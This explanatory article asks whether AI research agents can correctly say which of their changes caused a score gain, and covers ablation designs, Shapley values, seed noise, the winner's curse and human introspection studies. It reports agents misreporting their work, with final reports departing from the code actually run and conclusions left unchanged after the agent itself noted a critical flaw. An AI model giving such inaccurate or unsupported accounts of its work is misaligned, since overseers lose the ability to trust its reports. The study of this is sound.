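# Can AI research agents accurately report which of their changes caused an improvement?

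## What a research agent reports, and what it can know

A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. It consists of a large language model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model edit files, start jobs and read the results. Machine learning suits these agents because its experiments are programs and a computer can score the outcome. When the score rises, the agent usually also writes an explanation. A statement that names which of the agent's changes caused the result is called a self-attribution. The accuracy of these statements matters because they are read by the people who supervise automated research and by the agents that continue the work.

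### The research loop

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a simple cycle in which an agent, given a task and a grader, proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a minimal version, *autoresearch* (2026), in which the agent may edit only one file, the training code for a small language model. After each change, the agent trains the model for exactly five minutes and keeps the change only if the model now predicts unseen text better. At about twelve runs an hour, it completes roughly a hundred experiments overnight and produces a log and possibly a better model.

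Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, ran a far longer version in which one agent worked on a single problem in the design of image-recognition networks for about ten weeks, over about 150 submitted jobs. Before each experiment, the agent logs its motivation, the literature it draws on, the exact change and the compute budget. Afterwards, it adds the score, the difference from the best version so far (the "champion") and a short interpretation. If the score beats the champion's, the agent commits the change and the new version becomes the champion. Otherwise, it restores the old code and starts on the next hypothesis.

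Safdar and Saadeldin allowed one change per experiment and one experiment at a time, because running several in parallel would weaken the causal evidence from each. Many agents have no such rule. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAGLoop*, a candidate method often combines several design decisions, such as a data transformation, a representation, an objective and an optimization rule. The evaluator scores these decisions only as a group.

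### Three questions in one paragraph

Suppose an agent is trying to improve a small language model that scores 70 on some test. In a single run, it lowers the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's parameters), tightens the data filter (the rule for selecting training texts) and replaces the loss function (the measure of error that training minimizes). The score rises to 72. The agent keeps all three changes and reports: "Earlier runs suggested that noisy text was holding the model back. We therefore tightened the data filter and also adjusted the learning rate and the loss. Removing low-quality text raised the score by two points."

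The agent's account combines answers to three separate questions: what the agent changed, why it chose those changes, and which of them caused the gain.

Anyone can check what an agent changed by comparing the code before and after and reading the run logs, but agents can still describe it wrongly. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 runs, from eight pairings of harness and model on 100 research tasks in seven scientific domains, and had an AI judge compare each final report with the code, logs and data behind it. In 72.1% of the runs, the judge found that the code departed from the method the agent claimed to have used. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, the judge's findings matched theirs fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). So even a report's description of what the agent did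 needs checking. The check takes little effort, since the files needed to spot a false description are usually in the run's own directory.

Comparing files can't show why the agent chose the change, because that depends on the agent's own processing. In the example, the agent cites noisy text. That may be the reason, but the agent may instead have been influenced by how often strict filters appear in the papers the model learned from, or by a line in its prompt that favours work on data. Safdar and Saadeldin describe a real case of a hidden influence. Their agent kept proposing small, safe steps, and they attribute most of that habit to the commit-or-discard rule, which rewards any small improvement on the current position. They studied one agent on one problem, and they present this as an observation, not a controlled test. Such a rule can affect every proposal without appearing in any entry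 under "motivation". People also give confident but false accounts of why they chose something, which is known as confabulation.

Which change caused the gain depends on facts outside the agent, about a trained model, a body of text and a test. The answer would be the same if another agent, or a person with no theory, had made the same three edits.

These questions are easy to confuse in prose. The agent tightened the filter in the hope of a gain, and when the score improved, its reason for making the change became the explanation for the result. But someone who expected the gain to come from the learning rate would have predicted the same 72. Writing the prediction down before the run, as Safdar and Saadeldin's agent must, at least stops an explanation found afterwards from passing as a forecast, but it doesn't separate the effects of the three changes.

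Even a clean test of the filter alone would not show why it helped. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation*, a teaching chapter, describes a hypothetical study in which only the filter differs and the model improves. The filter may have helped by removing unsuitable records, by shifting the mix of topics the model saw in training, or in both ways. Repeating the comparison would confirm the improvement but not show which explanation is right. The agent in the example claimed that the filter worked by removing bad text, which is a stronger claim than that the filter caused the improvement.

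### Why the agent has no inside view of the cause

Several explanations fit the two scores, 70 and 72. The learning rate may have added both points, or the filter may have added three and the new loss function lost one. The filter and the loss function could also be useless alone and work only as a pair. This is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on which others are present. Wang and colleagues point out that, with two changes, the scores of the baseline and the full bundle don't even establish whether the second change helped or hurt once the first was in place, because nobody has measured the version with the first change alone.

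It is also possible that none of the three had any effect. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's starting values and the order of the data, and the same code run with another seed gives a somewhat different score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had judged one training recipe worse than another on the unstated assumption that rerunning a recipe would give the same score. Reruns with other seeds showed that scores varied between training runs by roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote.

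A loop that keeps whatever scores higher is especially prone to this, because some of a hundred runs in a night will score higher by luck. *AutoScientists* (2026) calls the result "champion pollution". To prevent it, the system measures the noise and requires a confirming run with a second seed whenever a gain falls within two standard deviations. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) likewise counts an improvement only if it exceeds the measured seed noise. These safeguards establish that there is a gain to explain, but not which edit produced it.

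That requires an ablation, a rerun with one part removed or replaced to see what it contributed. Here, someone would restore the old filter, keep the other two changes, and check whether the score drops.

The objection that an agent must know which change helped, because it did the work, assumes that the agent has privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own workings that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) base their definition of introspection on this idea in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They say a system introspects when it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature, and the sleeper wakes, looks at the thermometer and correctly concludes that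 they have a fever. This isn't introspection under their definition, because anyone in the room could have learned the same thing in the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have any privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes one test, which measures whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed.

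The dispute hardly matters for identifying the cause of a gain. An agent with perfect insight into its own states could say truthfully why it picked the filter, but the two-point gain arose in a different program that was adjusting a different set of parameters. In Safdar and Saadeldin's set-up, the agent is not even active while that program runs. It submits the job, ends its turn, and gets control back when the job has left the queue. It then reads the score from the training log.

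The agent would have the same problem if it had watched the whole process, or if it were improving its own harness. A claim that the filter caused the gain compares what happened with what would have happened without the filter. Introspection, however good, can reveal only what happened, so it can't supply the other half of that comparison.

An agent without controlled runs is in the same position as any well-informed reader of the same files. It may have seen more, such as forty discarded runs and their error messages, but that is ordinary evidence it could share. When it credits a change with an improvement, it is judging what is plausible from what tends to help in the literature and what it expected beforehand. A model that has learned a great deal about machine learning may guess well, and if ten earlier runs varied the learning rate to no effect, that is evidence against the learning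 rate as the cause. How often such guesses are right is an empirical question, but readers of the finished report may be unable to tell them from measurements.

An agent that ran the controls is much better placed to know which change helped, because it can read the answer from the results without any special insight. An agent that makes one change at a time already has such a control, because the previous best version is the version without the change. That comparison holds only for that version, and only as far as the noise allows. An agent can also misread its results. *RSI-Atlas* (2026), a technical report on testing research agents, records one agent that read its own ablation backwards.

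### Honest errors and misleading reports

Suppose an ablation later shows that the learning rate change produced the whole two-point gain and the filter contributed nothing. The agent's report was then wrong, but whether it was also unjustified depends on what evidence the agent had at the time.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish inaccuracy from lying in language models in general. A model is inaccurate when it believes something false. It lies when it states something that differs from what it believes, intending the receiver to take it as true. They use "belief" to mean only the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive.

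If the agent had seen only the two results, 70 and 72, then crediting the filter was an honest error, stated too confidently. If it had already run the version without the new filter, got 72 again, and still credited the filter, it had reason to think its report was misleading. A reviewer can often tell these cases apart with research agents, because the run directory shows which results existed before the agent wrote its conclusion.

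When an agent's report is wrong, the agent often, though not always, had access to the evidence against it. But a result on disk doesn't prove that the model took account of it. Fei and colleagues find that the evidence of most failures is in the agent's own directory and that the agent never makes the comparison, which looks more like carelessness than deceit. In the most common pattern, found in 82.5% of their 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during its own review, wrote it down, and left the conclusion unchanged. This is harder to explain as carelessness, because the agent had stated the contrary evidence itself. It still doesn't follow that the agent meant to mislead anyone. Fei and colleagues note that a self-review is only more text, and that nothing in these systems forces the report to change because of it. They also treat patterns of this kind as less certain findings,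 since judgments about self-review are harder to settle than a mismatch between a report and a code file.

A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. The agent might describe the filter at length, mention the gain, and leave out the ablation. The benchmark of Ren and colleagues covers only explicit falsehoods, so it would not count this as a lie, but a supervisor would still want to know about the omission. The remedy for an honest error is to do more controlled runs, but if the agent misreports the runs it has, someone else has to read them.

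### What a wrong attribution costs

Human researchers had this problem before AI agents did. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) argues that they too often propose many tweaks without proper ablations, which obscures where their gains come from. It cites a series of published improvements that their inventors had credited to new network architectures. A later study traced the gains to better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a researcher fixes before training.

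In an automated loop, the mistake directly affects the next experiment. The agent that credits its filter will probably try stricter filters next. It may spend a night on them while ignoring the learning rate, which caused the improvement, and a later edit may undo the lower rate without anyone seeing a reason to object. *RSI-Atlas* describes the danger as a wrong explanation leading the next round to try to fix the wrong limitation. The mistake doesn't show in the score, because the score did rise. Fei and colleagues found successes reached for the wrong reason in 43.8% of their runs.

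Some builders therefore refuse to pass on a gain they cannot explain. *AgentX* (2026), a system that improves industrial recommender models, has the agent state in advance the chain of effects by which a change should work, then checks each link against the training logs. This is weaker than an ablation, since a different cause could produce the same log patterns, but it can show that an explanation does not fit the logs. If a link is broken or unclear, the system treats even a better score as a "brake signal".

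In one experiment, the agent added a component that multiplied each input by a learned factor. The code was correct, and AUC, a measure of ranking quality, rose by 0.0003. A rule based only on the score would have recorded this as a success, but the system did not record the gain because its checks did not confirm the expected chain of effects. In the next round, the agent changed one line to add 1 to the factor. Under the original formula, a factor near zero had blocked almost all of the input. With the change, the same factor left the input almost unchanged, and training could proceed. AUC rose by 0.0022, about seven times as much, and the checks confirmed every step in the chain.

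## How to find which of several changes caused an improvement

Suppose a model scores 70 before either of two changes, 75 with change A alone, 74 with change B alone, and 76 with both. Assume for now that the scores involve no randomness. An agent that made both changes at once has seen only the 70 and the 76. Controlled reruns can supply the other two scores, but someone still has to decide which versions to run and how to calculate each change's contribution from their scores. The standard designs give different answers even in this simple case.

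### Removing one change or adding one

Most ablations start with the finished version and remove one change at a time. The effect of a change is the full score minus the score without it, as defined in *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an agent that ablates biology software. In the example, removing A leaves only B and lowers the score from 76 to 74, so A gets 2 points. Removing B lowers it to 75, so B gets 1. With n changes, this design needs n reruns and a score for the finished version. It helps developers simplify code by showing how dropping each change would affect the current score.

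The opposite design adds each change separately to the original version. It takes the same number of runs, and in it A adds 5 points and B adds 4. These numbers measure the effect of each change by itself, so they suit someone who wants to use a single change in another project.

A and B overlap, so their separate effects add up to 3 points when measured by removal and 9 when measured by addition, while the actual gain is 6. Perhaps both correct some of the same errors, so whichever is added second has fewer left to correct. The pattern reverses when two changes work only together. Adding either one alone then gains nothing, and removing either one loses the whole gain.

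### Running every combination

A full factorial design runs every combination of the changes, which takes 2^n versions for n changes. With two changes, the four scores give the size of the interaction: 76 − 75 − 74 + 70 = −3. Together, A and B gain three points less than the sum of their separate gains.

The number of versions doubles with every added change, so ten changes need 1,024. At the twelve runs an hour of Karpathy's *autoresearch*, that would take about three and a half days, but if each run lasted a day it would take almost three years. However, every run helps to estimate the average effect of each change, because half of the versions contain that change and half lack it (16 and 16 with five changes).

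*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) used such a design to test five parts of a language-model agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The agent used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to answer 100 questions that required combining several documents. Adding structured-reasoning instructions lowered the agent's score by 0.068, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it had only tool use, but raised the score by 0.094 when it also had planning and reflection. An ablation from a single starting point would have shown only one of these effects. However, each effect comes from one seed, and neither is statistically significant after Liu corrects for the number of comparisons.

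A fractional factorial runs a chosen part of the full set of combinations. With three changes, one can run A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together, which is four versions instead of eight. The estimated effect of A is the average of the two scores with A minus the average of the two without it. However, these four versions can't separate A's own effect from the interaction of B and C. Suppose the baseline score is 70, A does nothing, and B and C add 4 points only when used together. The four scores are then 70, 70, 70 and 74, and the estimate for A is (70 + 74)/2 − (70 + 70)/2 = 2 points. The estimates for B and C are also 2 points each.

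Testing a larger fraction of the possible versions separates more effects. With five changes, a well-chosen half of the 32 versions can distinguish every single effect and every two-way interaction, provided that interactions among three or more changes are negligible. If all interactions are negligible, sixteen versions can be enough to estimate the separate effects of ten changes. Liu's results give mixed support for such assumptions. A model that adds up five separate effects accounts for 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores, but most of that fit comes from tool use, which has a much larger effect than the other parts. The largest interaction that Liu reports involves three parts, though its confidence interval is very wide.

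### Following one path between two versions

*Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation* (Fawcett and Hoos, 2016) addressed the same problem before language-model agents existed. Automatic tuning tools had changed dozens of settings in programs that solve hard logic and planning problems, and the programs' developers wanted to know which changes mattered.

Their method builds a path from the old settings to the new ones. In the first round, it tries each change separately on the old version and keeps the one that helps most. In the next round, it tries each remaining change on top of that one, and so on until every setting has its new value. In the two-change example, it adds A first, for 5 points, and then B, for 1. Unlike the removal or addition scores, the gains along a path always sum to the total gain.

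A path with n changes needs up to n(n + 1)/2 new versions, and Fawcett and Hoos tested each version on a whole set of problems. With 25 changes and 1,000 problems, that is up to 325,000 runs. They reduced the number by racing the candidates in each round, dropping a candidate as soon as the results showed it was worse. For Spear, a solver for logic problems, racing cut the number of runs from about 70,000 to 29,000.

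The tuning tool had changed 21 of Spear's settings, and one of them, the rule for choosing which variable to decide next, produced 99.92% of the improvement. Crediting all 21 changes equally would have been badly wrong. In all five cases studied, between one and four settings explained more than 95% of the gain. But these gains were large, from threefold to more than four-hundredfold in speed, and a two-point gain on a benchmark may not come mostly from so few changes.

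The path also depends on its first steps. It leaves most combinations untested, and two changes that help only when combined may come late in the path because neither helps alone. Fawcett and Hoos therefore ran the analysis in both directions, from the old settings to the new and from the new to the old.

### Averaging over every order

If B comes first in the example, B gets 4 points and A gets 2. If A comes first, A gets 5 and B gets 1. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings, averages each change's points over all possible orders. A gets (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 and B gets (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, which add up to the 6-point improvement.

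For n changes, the value of change i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of the other changes, including the empty set, |S| is the number of changes in S, and v(S) is the score of the version that contains exactly those changes. The first bracket is the weight given to S, which is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the changes in S come before i. The second bracket is how much i adds to the score of the version with S. With two changes in total, each of the two possible sets has a weight of one half.

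The usual argument for the method is that the shares always sum to the total gain and that changes that behave identically get identical shares. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to the modules of an agent and describes it as a fair way to distribute credit even where modules help or hinder one another. The exact calculation needs all 2^n versions. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the joint behaviour of several agents, samples combinations at random instead, which takes less computation but adds sampling error.

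| Design | Versions to run | With 4 changes | With 10 changes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | n + 1 | 5 | 11 | The cost of dropping each change now |
| Add one at a time | n + 1 | 5 | 11 | What each change achieves by itself |
| Ablation path | up to n(n + 1)/2 + 1 | 11 | 56 | A few changes that give most of the gain |
| Full factorial | 2^n | 16 | 1,024 | How each effect depends on the other changes |
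| Half of a factorial | 2^(n − 1) | 8 | 512 | Average effects, if complex interactions are small |
| Exact Shapley value | 2^n | 16 | 1,024 | Average contribution over all orders |

These counts assume one run per version. Randomness multiplies all of them.

### Several correct answers

A's contribution is therefore 2, 5 or 3.5 points, depending on the design, and all three figures are valid. A contributes more than B in every design here, but with stronger interactions the ranking can also depend on the design.

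*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) examined which skill had improved when reinforcement learning raised the score of a search agent, a language model that answers questions by alternating between reasoning and looking things up. The study divided the agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search query, and giving the final answer. It assigned each role to either the trained model or the model from before that training, and tested all 16 combinations on the same 1,000 questions.

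For one agent, built on the small open model Llama-3.2-3B, training raised the share of correct answers from 12.6% to 44.2%, a gain of 31.6 points. Using the trained model only for the reasoning, and the untrained model for everything else, added 0.1 points. But Chandradevan and colleagues' interaction terms imply that the fully trained agent would lose 25.7 points if the untrained model did its reasoning. Better reasoning helped almost only in combination with the other trained skills, especially better decisions about when to search. Its Shapley value, which averages its contribution over every order in which the skills could be added, is 10.3 points.

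| Trained role | Added alone | Removed from the full agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.1 | 25.7 | 10.3 |
| Final answer | 7.0 | 17.8 | 10.8 |

The final answer matters far more than the reasoning when we measure the effect of adding each one, but the reasoning matters more when we measure the effect of removing each one. Their Shapley values are nearly equal. Asking which of the two caused more of the improvement is therefore ambiguous unless we specify the measure.

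The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but a change's share may not equal the effect of adding or removing it. In the earlier example, A's 3.5 points are the average of two effects, 5 and 2, so no rerun would show a change of 3.5. A developer deciding whether to delete A needs the 2-point effect. Chandradevan and colleagues warn that where interactions are large, the shares have to be read together with the interaction terms.

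A self-attribution is graded against the ablation ground truth, which is the best available estimate of each change's effect from controlled reruns. The grader has to choose the comparison before judging the answer, because an agent that reports "A added five points" is right under the addition design but wrong under the removal design. Some claims get the same grade under every design. In the two-change example, "A helped more than B" is always true and "B contributed nothing" is always false.

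### A component table from a self-improving agent

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) includes a similar table for changes that an agent made itself. Its system, AHE, improves a coding agent's harness without changing the language model, GPT-5.4. The initial harness had one tool, for running shell commands. Over ten rounds, an agent read the records of failed tasks, edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. About a third of those predictions were correct. The test was Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

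Afterwards, Lin and colleagues put four parts of the best harness into the starting version, each on its own. The parts were a long-term memory of lessons, the improved tools, the middleware (code that intervenes between the agent's steps) and the system prompt (the standing instructions).

| Version | Tasks solved | Difference from start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 69.7% | |
| Memory alone | 75.3% | +5.6 |
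| Tools alone | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware alone | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt alone | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

This is an addition design. The three positive gains sum to 11.1 points, but the actual gain was 7.3, so Lin and colleagues conclude that the parts overlap. They think the memory, the middleware and the prompt each push the agent to recheck its work before finishing, so an agent with all three wastes steps on redundant checks.

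That may be right, but the comparison leaves out the system prompt, which is also part of the final harness. Including its effect of −2.3 points brings the sum of the separate effects to 8.8 points and the shortfall to 1.5 points, just over one task out of 89.

The table also covers only six of the 16 possible combinations. It has no version with two or three of the parts, so readers can't use it to calculate how removing the memory from the final harness would change the score, or any part's Shapley value. The prompt might be harmful, as its score when added alone suggests, or it might help once the tools it refers to are in place. Lin and colleagues favour the second explanation, saying that the prompt's instructions depend on the other three parts. Running the final harness without the new prompt would test this.

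### Which of these differences could be chance

The main evaluation gave the agent two attempts at each task, for 178 attempts in all. If every attempt is independent and has the same probability p of success, the standard error of the score is the square root of p(1 − p)/178. This is the typical distance between a measured score and the long-run average. It is 3.4 percentage points at the starting score and 3.2 at the final score, which combine to give a standard error of about 4.7 points for the difference. By the usual 95% criterion, a difference between two versions must exceed roughly 9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

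No difference from the starting version meets the threshold, including the total gain of 7.3 points and the 5.6 points for memory. Only the 9.6-point gap between the full harness and the prompt-only version narrowly meets it, and that gap is the largest of the fifteen possible comparisons.

The evidence for overlap is weaker still. Calculating a shortfall means subtracting the starting score several times, so any luck in that score counts several times. On the same assumptions, the 3.8-point gap between 11.1 and 7.3 has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so this table can't show whether the parts interact, though they may well do so.

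The single-component runs may be noisier than this. Their scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, even within each difficulty level, whereas the starting and final scores include half tasks. This suggests that these four versions had only one attempt per task, which would put each of their standard errors nearer 4.7 points than 3.3. The comparison with the prompt-only version would then fail too.

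Both assumptions are simplifications that matter. Tasks vary in difficulty. An agent passes some every time and fails others every time, and those tasks add no noise when the same set is run again. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding agent gave the same verdict on 16 of 32 test cases and conflicting verdicts on the rest.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between runs on a larger scale, running each agent ten times on 500 programming tasks. For an agent that solved 34.4% of the tasks, the simple formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs, but they observed 1.5. For one that solved 63.5%, it predicts 2.2, but they observed 1.1. If the formula overstates the noise in AHE's scores to the same degree, the standard error of a difference falls to between 2.4 and 3.3 points. The total gain of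 7.3 points would then be distinguishable from noise, and the memory's effect of 5.6 points would be borderline. The effects of the tools, the middleware and the prompt would still be within the noise.

This more favourable estimate applies only to rerunning the same 89 tasks. A claim about coding tasks in general is more uncertain because it also depends on which tasks were chosen. Comparing the versions task by task could reduce that uncertainty somewhat, since they were all tested on the same tasks, but this requires the per-task results behind the percentages.

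### Why the best of many runs overstates its gain

Another problem with the 77.0% is that it is the highest score of the ten rounds. The previous round's harness scored 73.0%.

The highest of many noisy scores usually owes something to luck, which does not carry over to the next run. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give its expected size when a loop picks the best of K candidates on fresh test items:

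overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the fraction of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Suppose sixteen edits have true effects with a standard deviation of 1 point, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2. Then σ is 2.24 and h² is 0.2. On average, the edit with the highest measured effect will appear 4.0 points better than the average edit but will really be only 0.8 points better, with the other 3.2 points due to measurement noise.

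Hu and Tang tested this with a loop in which Qwen models, a family of open language models, repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored higher. When the loop scored candidates on 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on items the loop had never used. With 256 items, the gap fell to 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh items removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

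In Liu's first sweep over all 32 combinations, for example, tool use alone scored highest, at 0.284, but averaged 0.233 over ten seeds. The third-place combination scored 0.254 in the sweep but averaged 0.170, the lowest of the eleven averages Liu lists.

By a rough calculation, if all ten AHE harnesses had been equally good, the best score would still have exceeded their average by about one and a half standard errors, or 2.5 to 3.5 points on the lower noise estimate. They were probably not equally good, so the real overstatement is likely to be smaller than this, but even a smaller one would push the total gain back towards the borderline. However, Lin and colleagues also ran the final harness, unchanged, on three other models and on two other reasoning settings of GPT-5.4, and it beat the starting harness in all five cases, by 2.3 to 10.1 points. These runs used the same tasks, but their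 scores played no part in choosing the harness. The evidence that the harness as a whole helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any division of the credit among its parts.

Picking the version with the best score also distorts ablations. Suppose a version scored 77 partly by luck and would average 75 if rerun. Any useless part will then seem to be worth about 2 points, because removing it and rerunning the rest will give about 75. Researchers should therefore rerun the full version too, and compare the ablations with those new runs rather than with the score that got it selected.

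### How many runs a small effect needs

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise, but slowly. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two versions at the usual 5% significance level, it takes about 16 × (σ/δ)² runs of each version, where σ now stands for the standard deviation between runs of the same version. With the median noise that Bjarnason and colleagues found, 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

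With the same noise, confirming that removing B lowers the score by 1 point in the two-change example would take 36 runs with B and 36 without. The interaction of −3 is larger, but calculating it uses four noisy scores, so confirming it would take about 8 runs of each of the four versions.

The noise has to be measured for each set-up. The standard deviation over three runs on *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, ranged from 0.6 points for one agent to 3.9 for another. With a standard deviation of 3.9 points, detecting a 2-point effect would take about 60 runs of each version. Noise remains even when the model is set to always pick the most probable next word. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of at least 1 point with that setting.

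It also helps to check which tasks a difference comes from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054, and one task alone had contributed an advantage of 0.300. An agent must also average its repeated runs, because reporting only the best of several runs of the same code inflates its score with noise.

### When a careful ablation still misleads

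An ablation can give a precise but misleading result, most often because the replacement was not tuned as carefully as the change it replaced. Suppose an agent introduces a new loss function and tunes the learning rate to suit it. Restoring the old loss while keeping the new learning rate may lower the score by two points, even if the old loss would do just as well with its own learning rate. The drop would then come from the mismatch between the old loss and the new learning rate. A fair comparison puts the same effort into tuning the version without the change. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) includes a control of this kind for whole projects, which restricts the research agent to searching over hyperparameters with the same budget to see how much of its gain tuning alone can produce.

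The removed part may also contain more than its name suggests. Liu's tool-use component included the command the agent uses to submit its answer. Agents without tools therefore lacked the normal way to submit, and Liu notes that this partly explains the large credit given to tool use.

Effects can also change with scale. In Liu's experiments, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.072 and raised that of the 70-billion-parameter model by the same amount. The harm to the small model held up over ten seeds, but the benefit to the large one was measured with only one. Research agents often test ideas on small models and short training runs because those take less compute, and an attribution that is correct at that scale may not hold at a larger one.

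Finally, the ablated code may never have run. AHE's instructions to its agent include a warning that creating a new tool or middleware file is not enough, because the harness loads only the components listed in its configuration file. If the agent forgets to list a new file, removing that file changes nothing, and the ablation shows no effect. This result is correct for the file as installed, but it is not evidence about whether the idea works. Similarly, some of the settings that Fawcett and Hoos studied have no effect unless another setting is switched on, and their procedure skips these settings until they become active.

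A component can run and still appear useless because a later part of the system doesn't use its output. For this reason, *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), which tests modular agents by replacing one component at a time with an ideal version, records a component's role as "unresolved" when the replacement doesn't change the score. If the score rises, the component was a bottleneck. Before accepting that a component had no effect, one should check in the logs that its code ran and that removing it changed what the rest of the system received.

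## Experiments on people who explain their own choices and results

Psychologists were testing people's explanations in a similar way long before research agents existed. They vary one factor, measure how much it shifts people's judgments, and ask those people what influenced them. They then check the answers against the measured effect.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

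Since the stockings did not differ, their position must have influenced the group's choices. The experiment can't show which shoppers the position influenced, because some would have picked the right-most pair anyway. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that people may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics misread the case because they are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper may be right that she chose a pair because it looked sheerer to her, and still not know that its position made it look that way.

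In another experiment, which was close to an ablation, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. They cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the passage's average emotional impact, which changed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shortened version predicted much the same effect when shown the missing lines. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the question may have encouraged these answers, since asking how a passage affected someone suggests that it did.

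By their own account, the two psychologists predicted the effects of these factors no more accurately than the participants reported them. They had chosen factors whose effects they expected people to get wrong, but most of the factors they thought would matter had no effect, and many they thought would not matter affected people's behavior.

### Explanations built from plausibility

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a judgment by asking themselves, in effect, whether a given cause would plausibly produce the result, rather than by remembering how they reached it. The answer may come from a learned rule, a common belief about what influences people, or a loose association between the cause and the result. A stocking's knit or weave seems a more plausible reason for preferring it than its place on a table. Under this theory, people should report the real cause correctly when it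 is noticeable and plausible and no plausible but irrelevant factor competes with it.

If people arrive at their explanations this way, an outsider who shares their beliefs should give the same ones. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson report. Women read the application file of someone seeking a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five factors in a factorial design: the applicant's looks, her academic record, whether she spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how someone's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

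| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers correctly identified what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the measured effects. Most people share a sound theory of what makes someone seem intelligent. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports had little relation to the measured effects, and the observers' guesses were no more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

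The agreement between readers and observers is strong evidence, but the low accuracy figures are less reliable than they appear because each correlation covers only five factors. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 0.14 over five points is compatible with a true value from about −0.85 to 0.91.

In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes that people supposedly can't report. In their view, researchers should ask under what conditions people have such access instead of whether they have it.

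The inference from the observers is also open to question, since two people can give the same answer for different reasons. If a reader remembers that the academic record impressed her and an observer merely assumes that it did, their reports will match. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) makes the related objection that using the similarity between participants and observers as evidence confounds the test. It also argues that the data don't hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter wants to hear.

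The plausibility theory closely describes the position of a research agent that has changed several things at once and has no controlled runs, whether or not the theory is right about people. Critics can argue that a person's judgment took place in the person's own mind, where some trace of the process may remain. That argument doesn't apply to the agent, because the gain it is explaining arose in a separate training run.

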